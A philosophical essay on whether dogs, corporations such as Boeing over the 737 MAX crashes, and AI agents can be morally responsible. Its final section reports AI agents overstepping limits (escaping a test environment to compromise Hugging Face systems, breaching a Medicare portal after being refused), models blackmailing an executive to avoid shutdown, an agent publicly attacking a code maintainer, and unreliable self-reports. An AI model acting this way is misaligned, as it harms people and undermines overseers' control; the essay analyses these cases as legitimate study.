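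Two groups can differ without a sharp line between them. Some men are bald, even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. A drawback of Simoneau-Gilbert's gradualism is that it counts newborn babies as moral agents of the lowest degree, because they catch one another's distress. That makes "agent" a very weak word. She can accept this because she separates agency from responsibility, and does not think that emotional contagion alone makes anyone responsible.

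Simoneau-Gilbert's treatment of responsibility is more useful than the gradualism. Rowlands argued that if animals were agents even to a small degree, we would have to give a pig that steals turnips a small punishment. She replies that limited agency means being responsible for fewer things, not being slightly responsible for everything. A pig may not know that turnips can belong to anyone, but it may still understand something about biting. The philosopher Paul Shapiro makes the same point about a four-year-old, who can be responsible for hitting his sister but not for pointing at a disabled stranger in the street.

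### From the pack to the household

Even if Behdadi is right that Jethro is answerable to Zeke, it does not follow that Jethro is answerable to us. The philosopher Asia Ferrin, who thinks some animals are morally responsible, suggests that they are accountable only within their own species, because we do not share enough of a social life or a language with them. Wolves can tell when another wolf is angry and what it wants, but a wild wolf would see an angry human only as a threat.

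Dogs are different because they live with us. Christiane Bailey, in *Who Calls the Shots?*, distinguishes two meanings of "moral community". The wider one includes all beings that matter morally, and the narrower one includes beings that have obligations to and expectations of one another. A dog belongs to the wider community because it can suffer. Behdadi (2024), in *Blame as participant anger*, argues that it can also belong to the narrower one, as someone who blames even if it cannot fairly be blamed. In one example, a dog called Molly is lying on a sofa when a visitor reaches out to pat her head. She ducks and licks her snout, then flattens her ears, then growls, and when he persists she snaps at the air. Behdadi takes this as a complaint to the visitor about how he is treating her.

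Shoemaker has suggested that babies and bears may get angry only because something frustrates them. Molly's snap looks like more than frustration, since it is aimed at the visitor and gets stronger as he ignores it. But a rattlesnake also warns people without blaming them. The question is whether Molly minds the visitor's disregard or only being touched. Behdadi cites experiments that suggest dogs take people's intentions into account. If Molly put up with the same clumsy pat from a toddler, that would be some evidence that she does too.

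It is harder to say whether we can also blame Molly. Simoneau-Gilbert thinks we may sometimes hold pet dogs responsible, for instance when one bites a member of the family for no reason, because dogs can recognise both the pain and the anger that follows. She grants that we train dogs rather than morally educate them, since nobody can explain to a dog why biting is wrong. Horowitz's results make such confidence risky, since her dogs reacted to anger whether or not they had misbehaved. A dog that is told off immediately after biting may connect the two, but that would meet only Schlick's very low standard.

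So behaving well with other dogs does not by itself give a dog standing among people. A wolf may be the fairest player in its pack and still have no standing to complain to us or answer to us. Molly has some standing, mostly to object, because she and the people around her have learned to read one another. If the visitor ignores four warnings and gets bitten, his host will probably tell him it was his own fault.

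## Corporations: blame for agents that feel nothing

Few people think a company feels anything, yet courts convict companies, customers boycott them, and victims demand apologies from them. If it makes sense to blame the company itself in these ways, then the target of blame does not always have to be conscious.

### The case against Boeing

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed soon after take-off and killed 157. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS.

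In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the aviation regulator, the FAA, but not with killing anyone. The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) sets out facts that Boeing has accepted as true. Boeing wanted the FAA to require only "Level B" training for the new model, which pilots could do on a tablet in a few hours. Simulator training would have cost the airlines far more. In 2015 Boeing told the FAA group responsible for training that MCAS worked only in a rare high-speed turn. It later extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range, including the low speeds around take-off and landing. Boeing told the FAA staff who judged airworthiness about the change, but not the training group.

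In November 2016 the MAX's chief technical pilot, whose team dealt with the training group, noticed the change in a simulator. He told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that it wasn't a lie because no one had told them about the change. According to the agreed facts, the two then deliberately kept it from the training group. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors charged no other individual. Boeing had already accepted responsibility for a conspiracy that it could have committed only through its employees.

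Under the 2021 deal, Boeing agreed to pay a penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the heirs of the dead. Prosecutors would drop the charge if the company also ran a proper anti-fraud programme for three years. In May 2024 they decided it had not. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the heirs, and invested at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November because he thought he had no authority to refuse, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

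The families disagreed about the deal. Some wanted a public trial, the prosecution of former company officials and a heavier financial penalty (Fortune, 2025). Thirty-one families asked the appeals court to revive the case (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but on 31 March 2026 it refused. The court held that prosecutors had respected the families' legal rights as crime victims and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. It also held that the families could no longer challenge the 2021 deal because Boeing's breach had ended it. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained that the same court had called that challenge premature in 2023 (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In April the families asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). By 1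 September payments from the second fund were about to begin, and Ryan (2026), in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, describes the criminal case as over.

### Pettit's three conditions

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in a 2007 article, "Responsibility Incorporated", that a company can be responsible in its own right, in addition to the people who work for it. He and Christian List developed the argument in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. On their account, an agent is responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

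- The choice is normatively significant, meaning that the agent could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- The agent has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options.
- The agent has the control it needs to choose between them.

The conditions for blame do not include consciousness. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, applies them to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions laws. The company's choice placed burdens on others that it had no right to impose, it could know what those burdens were, and nobody forced it to break the law.

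It is easy to agree that someone at Volkswagen met these conditions. Pettit has to show that the company itself did, so he needs judgements that belong to the company and not just to the people in it.

### A committee at odds with its members

Suppose a firm that makes pumps for delivering drugs to hospital patients discovers a fault in them. A committee of three must decide whether to warn the hospitals. The firm's rules allow silence only if the fault is rare, nurses will notice it at once, and they can easily correct it.

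| | Is it rare? | Will nurses notice? | Can they correct it? | May the firm stay silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bruno | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Celia | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee follows the majority in every column, it contradicts itself by holding that the fault meets all three tests for silence and that the firm may not stay silent. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts with several judges.

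A firm has to give consistent reasons to customers and regulators, so it needs a way to keep its judgments consistent. If the committee votes on the three questions and bases its decision on the answers, the firm stays silent even though every member thinks it should give a warning. With only two questions, the same procedure can produce a decision that two of the three members reject.

Now suppose a patient dies because of the fault. Each member can truthfully claim to have thought the hospitals needed a warning. Pettit argues that if we could blame only individuals, there would sometimes be too little blame to match a serious wrong. Holding the firm responsible as well gives its members a reason to change how it makes decisions.

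The example shows that a group's judgement on a question can differ from what all its members think about it, but it is less convincing as a case where individuals escape blame. Asha, Bruno and Celia can see the result before they leave the room, and if all three think it is wrong, they should say so. The firm's judgement also follows entirely from their votes and a rule that people adopted. List and Pettit accept this dependence. They deny only that we can work out the group's view by counting members' views one question at a time.

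The closest parallel in Boeing's deception, which involved no such vote, is the period between the extension of MCAS and the simulator session of November 2016. Some people at Boeing knew what the software could now do. Others had told the training group something that was no longer true, and their messages suggest that they did not know this. For those months the company was misleading a regulator, although the team that dealt with the training group was not lying. This looks like a failing of the organisation, though it may have been someone's job to pass the news on.

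Prosecutors based their case against Boeing on what two employees did at work, partly for Boeing's benefit. Under US federal law, that is enough to make a company guilty, so a conviction would not have shown that Boeing met Pettit's conditions.

### Do only members act?

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, argued in a 1983 paper that companies are not morally responsible for anything they do. On his view, the person responsible for an act is the one who originates it, by forming the intention and carrying it out with their own body. A company has no body, and everything it does is done by people who could have refused. So when we say that Boeing deceived the FAA, we can only be talking about the people who did it.

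Pettit answers by comparing the company to water boiling in a sealed flask until the flask cracks. One molecule triggers the crack, but because the water was boiling, another would have triggered it if that one had not. Both the molecule and the boiling help to explain the crack. In the same way, an employee controls what he does, while the company may control it too, by arranging matters so that someone else would have done it if he had not.

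There is some evidence that Boeing exerted this kind of control. In 2014 the chief technical pilot wrote that if the company lost Level B, the blame for costing it tens of millions of dollars would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". Anyone in that post would have felt the pressure, but not everyone would necessarily have given in. Other Boeing staff had told the airworthiness officials about the same change, and a more scrupulous pilot might well have reported it too. If so, Velasquez's description of the deception is the better one.

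The later failures fit Pettit's account better. In risk assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing found that doing assembly work out of sequence could lead it to deliver aircraft that were not airworthy. According to the Justice Department, senior executives cared more about moving aircraft through the factories than about reducing such work. At a plant in South Carolina, employees stamped records for steps they had not completed, and nobody had trained them effectively in what a stamp meant. Replacing one of these workers with another untrained worker would probably have changed little. Velasquez can still rightly blame the executives. But their decisions do not fully explain the failures, because the compliance staff responsible for preventing fraud took no part in the risk assessments.

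### Can a company do without the feeling of guilt?

Even if companies act, they may be unsuitable targets of blame. The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall argues that blame calls for an emotional response, above all guilt, and that a company cannot respond this way because it has no feelings. Fines and regulations may still be useful, but resenting a company would be a mistake.

Christopher Thompson makes a related argument, which Piovarchy discusses. He thinks guilt has to be about a person, namely oneself, while a company can only have attitudes to propositions, such as the proposition that it broke a rule. So it can register that it hurt people without caring about them. When we blame wrongdoers, we want them to care, not just to act as if they did. Thompson therefore thinks we should take Strawson's objective attitude to companies, which he compares to psychopaths.

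In "Corporate Crocodile Tears?" (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply by separating the parts of guilt. A guilty person believes she is to blame for breaking a norm, feels bad about it, and is motivated to apologise, make amends and do better. They argue that if companies are agents at all, they can have the belief and the motivation, because their procedures can register a wrong and direct staff to put it right. They think these capacities are what moral agency plausibly requires.

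A company might apologise only out of self-interest, but so might a person. We judge a person's sincerity by watching what they do, especially when nobody is forcing them, and we can apply the same test to Boeing.

At a Senate hearing in June 2024, Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, turned to relatives of the dead and apologised for the grief the company had caused. The apology is weak evidence about the company. Calhoun may have been sincere, but the regret was his own, he had run Boeing only since 2020, and he apologised a month after prosecutors announced that Boeing had broken the 2021 deal. The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, an official record of the case, notes that Boeing had pleaded not guilty in January 2023, two years after admitting the facts, though that plea may have been a formality. The 2025 agreement forbids anyone speaking for Boeing to contradict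 its admission of responsibility, so if the company stands by that admission, that is little evidence of remorse.

The payments did more for the families. The second fund comes to about $1.28 million for each person who died, on top of about $1.45 million each from the first. The 2025 agreement also bars Boeing from using this money as a reason to block other claims. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that the jury in one civil case awarded $29 million to the family of an engineer killed on Flight 302. But Boeing agreed to both funds in return for avoiding prosecution, so even a company indifferent to the dead might have made these amends.

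The reforms are the best evidence that something at Boeing functioned as guilt does in a person. Boeing appointed its first global chief compliance officer in May 2020, before it signed any deal, though it was already under investigation. It also introduced rules for communicating with regulators and trained staff to be open with them, which addressed the kind of wrong it had committed. It did not extend the lesson far enough, like Ben, who learned to leave his sister's diary alone and then read her letters. Boeing received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping and responded with training, but did too little to check whether the training worked. By 2025 prosecutors saw meaningful improvement, though they still required an outside consultant to check on the company.

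Neither money nor compliance staff could give the families a public explanation of Boeing's conduct, and without a trial of the company, nobody had to provide one. Boeing admitted to deceiving the FAA but did not admit to wronging the passengers. Prosecutors at first believed that the dead were not legally crime victims, but O'Connor ruled in 2022 that they were. Fortune (2025) reports the government's view that a jury might have spared Boeing any further punishment. That is a serious reason to settle, but it does not make the settlement a substitute for an explanation.

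The 2025 agreement required Boeing's board to meet the families and discuss the company's conduct and its effect on them. At least 80 per cent of the directors had to attend in person, and directors had to stay for the whole meeting. McKenna holds that blame begins a conversation, and this meeting is the part of the agreement most like one. It also supports Sepinwall, because the agreement had to bring people into the room for the families to face someone who could be moved by what they said.

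Björnsson and Hess can reply that a half-hearted wrongdoer is still a moral agent, which seems right. Boeing's record does not refute their claim about what companies can do, but much of it is also what we would expect from a company that only wanted to avoid a conviction.

### Blame as protest

Piovarchy avoids the problem by denying that blame requires guilt. His 2023 paper extends to groups the attributionist view that Smith and Talbert take of individuals, on which an agent is blameworthy if its act expresses an objectionable judgement about what counts as a reason. (Elsewhere he has endorsed theories that make control a condition of responsibility, and he asks readers to treat the two sets of arguments as independent.)

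He imagines a company, ACME, whose founders wrote its constitution so that it can never weigh environmental harm against profit. ACME knowingly poisons a river in the Amazon. By List and Pettit's conditions it seems to have an excuse, because it could not judge the harm properly or choose to prevent it. Yet villagers who learned about its constitution would still be angry. A second company, Wonka, also poisons a river, but it has a good excuse because it does not know, and has no reason to suspect, that its waste is toxic. ACME knows what its waste will do and treats the villagers' suffering as no reason to stop.

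On this view, blame is a protest against that attitude. Blame makes sense whether or not the company can feel anything, because it also addresses everyone else who helps to maintain moral standards. Piovarchy adds that people's anger at companies often subsides when the companies apologise and repair the damage. Even if we want guilt before we stop blaming, it doesn't follow that blame was fitting only because guilt was possible.

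The obvious alternative is to blame ACME's founders. Piovarchy replies that the villagers are angry about the poison in their river now, not only about a clause somebody drafted years ago, though he admits that some readers won't share his reaction. His reply seems reasonable, but it shows only that the villagers' anger has a present target. That target could still be the managers who carry out ACME's policy rather than ACME itself.

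Piovarchy's account is easier to apply to Boeing's factories than to its deception of the FAA. If the prosecutors are right, the company had identified a risk to passengers and kept giving priority to production. That is a judgement about how much the risk mattered, and the families can protest against it whether or not any director felt remorse. But Boeing told one part of the FAA about MCAS and kept it from another, so the deception may not have expressed any single attitude. Piovarchy allows that a group is less of an agent if its decisions are too haphazard.

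People also blame groups that none of these theories covers. Knudsen (2023), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, points out that people direct reactive attitudes even at groups that lack some of the capacities of a responsible agent, and concludes that more kinds of group are responsible than most philosophers allow. One could equally conclude that people's anger at a group is poor evidence of what the group is like.

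### The people inside

Piovarchy suggests that fairness matters less when we blame companies, because blame cannot hurt them. One could therefore make control a condition for blaming humans but not for blaming companies. This holds for the company alone, but what we do to it can harm people. Shareholders pay for a $243.6 million penalty, and they may include pension savers who had never heard of MCAS. Employees who did nothing wrong may feel ashamed when strangers ask where they work. The usual worries about fairness therefore apply to these people.

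The people in a company also supply many of its apparent abilities as an agent. Boeing can register that 346 deaths matter because some of its engineers, managers and directors understand what it is to lose someone. Its procedures can pass that understanding on or block it, as they blocked the news about MCAS, but nobody has shown that they could produce it on their own. Companies are therefore weak evidence that an agent can grasp moral reasons with no consciousness anywhere in it. Björnsson and Hess need only the weaker claim that the company itself need not be conscious. List has since applied the three conditions to AI systems, which have no human members to supply that understanding.

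Finally, blaming the company leaves open whom else to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* separates the question of whether a group is responsible from the questions of whether its members then become responsible and how to distribute the blame among them. Pettit thinks the company's responsibility adds to that of its members rather than replacing it. Sepinwall has defended holding executives responsible for corporate crimes in which they took no part, which would go further than the families' demand that prosecutors pursue former officials.

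The 2025 agreement protects no individual from prosecution, but in practice it has been hard to hold anyone but the company responsible. According to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*, a Delaware court dismissed a suit that sought to hold directors and officers responsible for failings that led up to a later accident, in which a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024. Blaming only the company, which cannot feel the blame, is convenient for everyone who works there, so the families who wanted officials in court had reason to object.

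## AI agents built on language models: competent conduct with an uncertain inner life

Unlike a company, an AI agent has no members who can supply it with moral understanding. It has learned instead from a vast amount of writing in which people argue, blame, apologise and explain themselves, and it can do all of these in words.

Most AI agents in use in late 2026 combine a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by predicting it, with software that lets the model plan, keep notes and operate other programs. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's *Artificial Persons* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as the most capable and widely used. Such agents can work on long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, almost always after only an opening instruction. Agents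 also do things their developers do not want. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* describes an incident that OpenAI reported on 21 July 2026, in which one of its agents broke out of a test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A language-model agent faces situations that nobody wrote a rule for, unlike a care robot on a medicine round, which has one job and a short list of rules. The agent therefore needs something like moral judgement, and researchers have tried to find out whether it has any.

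### Right answers and the reasons behind them

Eyal Aharoni, who had asked prisoners to sort moral wrongs from broken conventions, later tried a similar exercise with GPT-4. In 2024 he and his colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of explanations of why an act was or was not wrong. A person had written one of each pair and GPT-4 the other, but the participants did not know this. They rated GPT-4's explanations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. When told that a computer had written one of each pair, they identified it more often than chance would predict, possibly because its explanations were better.

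This shows that the model wrote good explanations, but not that the considerations in them had led it to its verdicts. One way to check is to reword a question while leaving the moral considerations alone. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) did this with four models and compared them with a sample of 285 people. The models leaned towards answering "no", so asking the same question the other way round could reverse their advice. People did not have this bias. The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Cheung and her colleagues suspect that both biases come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

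Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and a model whose answer depends on whether "no" means helping or not helping does not meet that requirement. But the models tested date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the results are more useful for deciding how to test a model than for judging what today's models do. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since argued that testers should check for moral competence, meaning that a model's good answers rest on the relevant considerations, and not just whether the answers are good.

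A model can also act against its own judgement. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 leading models the job of handling email at an invented company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself, and these models are now old. In their reasoning, the models often wrote that blackmail was unethical before going ahead. Carl likewise knew what other people would think of him for borrowing money from his grieving colleague.

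Asking an agent why it acted may not reveal its reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) summarises research in which Jack Lindsey planted the representation of a known concept in a model's internal activity and checked whether the model reported it. Models sometimes did, but very unreliably. An agent's account of its own reasons may therefore be a plausible guess, like those of the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, and should not be treated as a confession. But poor self-knowledge does not prove that an agent lacks reasons, and shoppers are still responsible for what they buy.

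### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. On 10 September they emailed the agency that runs Medicare at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the email for a day and a half. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI had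 found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, blamed the company. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he told reporters he had complained to its chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government. OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend". The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, came closest to blaming the agent. He compared the data to something behind a low fence, and said the agent had climbed the fence although nobody asked it to. But he concluded that companies were developing the technology without safeguards.

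The company also answered for what the models did. On 29 September it published an apology, with money for cyber defences and a local task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman did not attend, Pearlman (2026) notes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon's opening statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), said that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to".

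Officials wanted to know what the agent had done, much as crash investigators want to know what a flight-control system did, and they got their answers from OpenAI. Nobody on record asked the agent to explain itself, apologise or make amends. Strawson called this the objective attitude, and everyone involved seems to have adopted it naturally.

One reason is that complaining to OpenAI is likely to achieve something, because the company has money, staff and a future that it cares about. Another is that there may have been no agent left to complain to. A run of an agent normally ends when its task does, and a new run of the same model does not remember it. If an official had questioned the model in September, the model would have had to read the logs to find out what had happened, like everyone else. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a person's moral powers must persist over time, which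 rules out a model that runs for a few minutes and stops.

Neither reason shows that the agent did nothing blameworthy in June. Talbert and Piovarchy would ask whether its conduct expressed an objectionable judgement about what counts as a reason. Marles said that the agent turned to unauthorised access when the portal denied it information. If so, it treated the refusal as an obstacle when it should have treated it as a reason to stop. The agent is more like the care robot that learned a shortcut than the one with a faulty scanner, because it went on pursuing its task competently. The public record does not show whether it represented the refusal as a prohibition. If it merely tried the next thing that might work, it showed no contempt, and it is a much weaker candidate for blame than if it noted that it was not allowed in and went in anyway.

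OpenAI's statement that it did not intend the breach defends the company but does not settle whether the AI agent intended it, though it is sometimes taken to. Similarly, a teenager may break a window on purpose even if the parents did not intend it.

### An agent that apologised

People sometimes address their complaints to the agent itself. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs, described one such exchange on his blog in February 2026. He had rejected an AI agent's code because the project wanted a human behind each contribution. The agent then published an article that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh told the agent that the attack was inappropriate but that he would show it some grace, since people and agents were still working out how to deal with each other. The agent posted an apology.

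This exchange appears to have every stage of the conversation that McKenna describes, ending in something like forgiveness. But the apology doesn't establish that the agent was capable of uptake, because language models have learned to produce apologies after a rebuke, and the agent gave up nothing by apologizing. As with a child's "sorry", the test is what the agent does next. If an agent that keeps its memory from one day to the next stopped attacking people and could say which other cases the lesson covered, that would be some evidence that it had taken the complaint in, though not that it felt guilt.

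The person who had set the agent running, and who could have felt ashamed, came forward only later, and anonymously.

### How people blame machines in experiments

The Australian reaction is a little surprising given the experiments. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2021) asked people to judge bail decisions in which the adviser was either a computer program or a human. Participants blamed the two to a similar degree and thought both should justify their decisions, but they assigned duties for the future more to the human. In another 2021 paper, Lima and other colleagues questioned more than 3,000 people about harms caused by automated systems. Participants wanted to punish the systems, though they thought the systems had very little mind. They did not think punishment would deter the systems or give anyone retribution, and they were unwilling to let the systems own the assets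 needed to pay a fine.

Lima and colleagues point out that those answers do not fit together. Perhaps people want someone punished and have not thought about how a machine could be. Or the format may be responsible, since anyone given a scale from "no punishment" to "a lot" for the machine will probably use it. A rating of four out of seven could reflect either resentment or a wish to see the machine switched off. In the Medicare case, nobody gave Albanese a scale, and there was a rich and well-known company to be angry with.

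In three studies by Minjoo Joo (2024), participants who saw an AI system as having a more human-like mind blamed it more for its transgressions, and there were signs that they blamed the company involved less. This suggests that the people who build and sell an agent benefit from making it seem like a person. That is a good reason for caution about Coeckelbergh's idea that we should ascribe responsibility to robots based on how they appear.

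People extend to machines at least some of the practices by which we hold one another responsible, and they do so without prompting from philosophers. This is evidence against the claim that those practices cannot include machines, but it is not evidence that machines are blameworthy.

### Responsible in some sense

Daniel Tigard (2021) thinks that the question of whether a machine can be responsible is too coarse, so he divides it using Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility. A machine might qualify for one kind but not others. He finds accountability the most workable kind for machines, because people can impose consequences on a machine, by correcting or restricting it, that change what it does.

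Accountability is an odd choice, since Shoemaker ties it to empathy, which a machine seems least likely to have. Tigard can include machines because he focuses on what we do to the agent afterwards, which comes close to Schlick's very low standard. If we keep Shoemaker's own conditions, attributability looks more promising for AI agents. A trained model has fairly stable tendencies across runs, which its developers measure before release, so calling a model reckless or too eager to please describes something lasting about it that its acts express. But Shoemaker's account of character also requires the model to *care* about something, and these tendencies don't show that it does. Answerability falls in between. Agents can weigh reasons for and against an option in writing, which no dog can do, but their reports about their reasons are unreliable.

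Christian List's work offers a way into the question of whether an agent controls what it does. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets out three conditions that he takes to be jointly sufficient for free will:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
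- **Causal control:** its beliefs and goals are what make the difference to its actions. If it had lacked the goal, it would have acted differently, and with the same goal in similar circumstances it would have acted the same.

List proposes testing whether a system meets them by asking whether we can explain it clearly better as a choosing agent than as a mechanism. A chess computer fails this test, because describing it as a device that maps each board position to a move explains it just as well. The Medicare agent does better. When it failed to get data from one agency and moved on to another, the natural explanation is that it was looking for spending data and expected to find some there. Listing billions of arithmetical operations would not explain this as usefully.

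Since those operations may be deterministic, the second condition looks like a problem. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. The exact state of every component may allow only one next step, but the agent's goals and beliefs alone allow several, because many different component states could underlie them. On this view, the agent could have reported the public figures and stopped. This seems to weaken Johnson's claim that computers can never have the right kind of freedom, though someone who thinks responsibility requires real indeterminism will object that List has described our ignorance, not the agent's freedom.

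List does not claim that any present system has free will. He holds that responsibility requires both free will and moral cognition, which he thinks other animals largely lack. He denies that consciousness is conceptually required for free will. In a 2021 paper he argued that regulators should allow autonomous systems into high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or if someone has accepted liability in advance. The second option is the useful one because it doesn't require deciding what an AI agent understands.

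Altehenger and Menges, writing partly in response to List's call to prepare our rules for such systems, include changing behaviour and signalling values among the functions of blame. They conclude only that there is *a* reason to extend blame to AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh. Other reasons seem to outweigh it in the case of the Medicare breach. When Albanese complained to Altman, he protested at the breach, signalled that Australia would not put up with it and brought about some changes at OpenAI. Blaming the agent as well would have added nothing to this, and might have weakened the message that the company was at fault.

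### Whether an agent needs to feel anything

Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms are not moral agents because they lack sentience. She compares them to philosophical zombies, imagined beings that behave exactly like us but have no experience. In her view, someone who has never felt pain does not understand what it means to inflict it, and for an algorithm, values are items on a list with numbers attached. She argues that beings without feelings cannot value anything and therefore cannot act for moral reasons.

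Jen Semler disagrees in a 2024 paper, *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*. She considers the capacities that moral agency plausibly requires, such as acting, responding to moral reasons and understanding them, and asks whether each needs subjective experience. She finds no good argument that any of them does. Semler thinks many people's feeling that a moral agent must be conscious may arise because every moral agent we have met so far has been.

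The main question is what "understanding" covers. People born unable to feel physical pain still know that it is wrong to hurt others, which counts against the simplest version of Véliz's claim. She can reply that these people have other kinds of suffering to reason from, such as fear and grief, while an algorithm has none. Shoemaker's picnickers, who could learn the aliens' rule about grass without seeing its point, resemble algorithms more than they resemble Carl, who minds when someone cheats him. If language models feel nothing, they lack that starting point, and they may not see why human suffering matters even though they know a great deal about it.

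Semler could say that we are picturing the wrong kind of knowledge. A model that recognised suffering in unfamiliar cases, gave it the right weight against other things and changed its conduct accordingly would differ from the picnickers, who can only follow the aliens' rule. That seems right, and it makes much of the dispute a question about what agents reliably do. But it leaves open whether such a model would act for the sake of the person who suffers or only do what someone acting for their sake would do. Nobody has a test for that, or for whether present models have experiences.

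Robert Sparrow has given two arguments against machine responsibility. In one of them, *Killer Robots* (2007), he asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He argued that neither the programmers nor the officer who sent it out could foresee what it would choose. The machine couldn't be responsible either, because we can only hold someone responsible if we can punish them, and punishment requires that they suffer. He concluded that nobody would be responsible, so using such weapons would be wrong. The premise about punishment is open to doubt, since we hold companies responsible although fines don't make them suffer. The premise about programmers also looks weaker when they know that their systems sometimes do what they were told not to. Developers could not have predicted the Medicare breach in detail, but they could foresee that an agent without the usual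 safeguards might do something similar.

In *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021), Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and that the force of what someone says about it comes partly from the life they have led. Advice about whether to forgive a dying father sounds different from someone who once had to decide. A machine has led no such life, so Sparrow thinks it can offer only a shallow imitation of ethics. This is a good account of why the model's excellent explanations in Aharoni's study might leave a reader unmoved once the source is known. It is less clear that the argument bears on responsibility, since we blame a nineteen-year-old for breaking into things even though he has too little experience of life to speak with much authority on forgiveness.

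Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) grant, for the sake of argument, that a robot might have every capacity that moral agency requires, but they argue that its history would still count against holding it responsible. They rely on Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends on how a person acquired their values. Suppose brainwashers replace a woman's values overnight with someone else's. She may reflect, plan and control herself as well as before, but the values she acts on are not her own, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to assess them. Designers install a robot's values in a similar way.

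This argument is hard to apply to a language-model agent for two reasons. Someone took away the brainwashed woman's own values, but no agent existed before the training to have its values taken away. The argument also fits best when the designers chose the values that led to the act, and OpenAI says nobody intended what the Medicare agent did. The agent's conduct therefore looks less like a puppet's and more like the result of an upbringing that went wrong, such as JoJo's. People who excuse JoJo, the dictator's son, can excuse the agent on the same ground, but attributionists, who blame him, need a different reason to excuse it.

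### Personhood as a set of assigned duties

Some recent proposals set these questions aside. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers on something because doing so is useful. A society can confer some of these without the others. For example, an AI agent could be sanctioned without having a vote, and could sign contracts without anyone deciding that it is conscious.

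Leibo and colleagues take as their model an old rule of maritime law that lets a court arrest a ship. Owners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so people with a claim can sue the ship itself, and the court can sell it to pay them. The rule works this way even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies and then harms someone. A court could seize the agent's funds or shut down its software.

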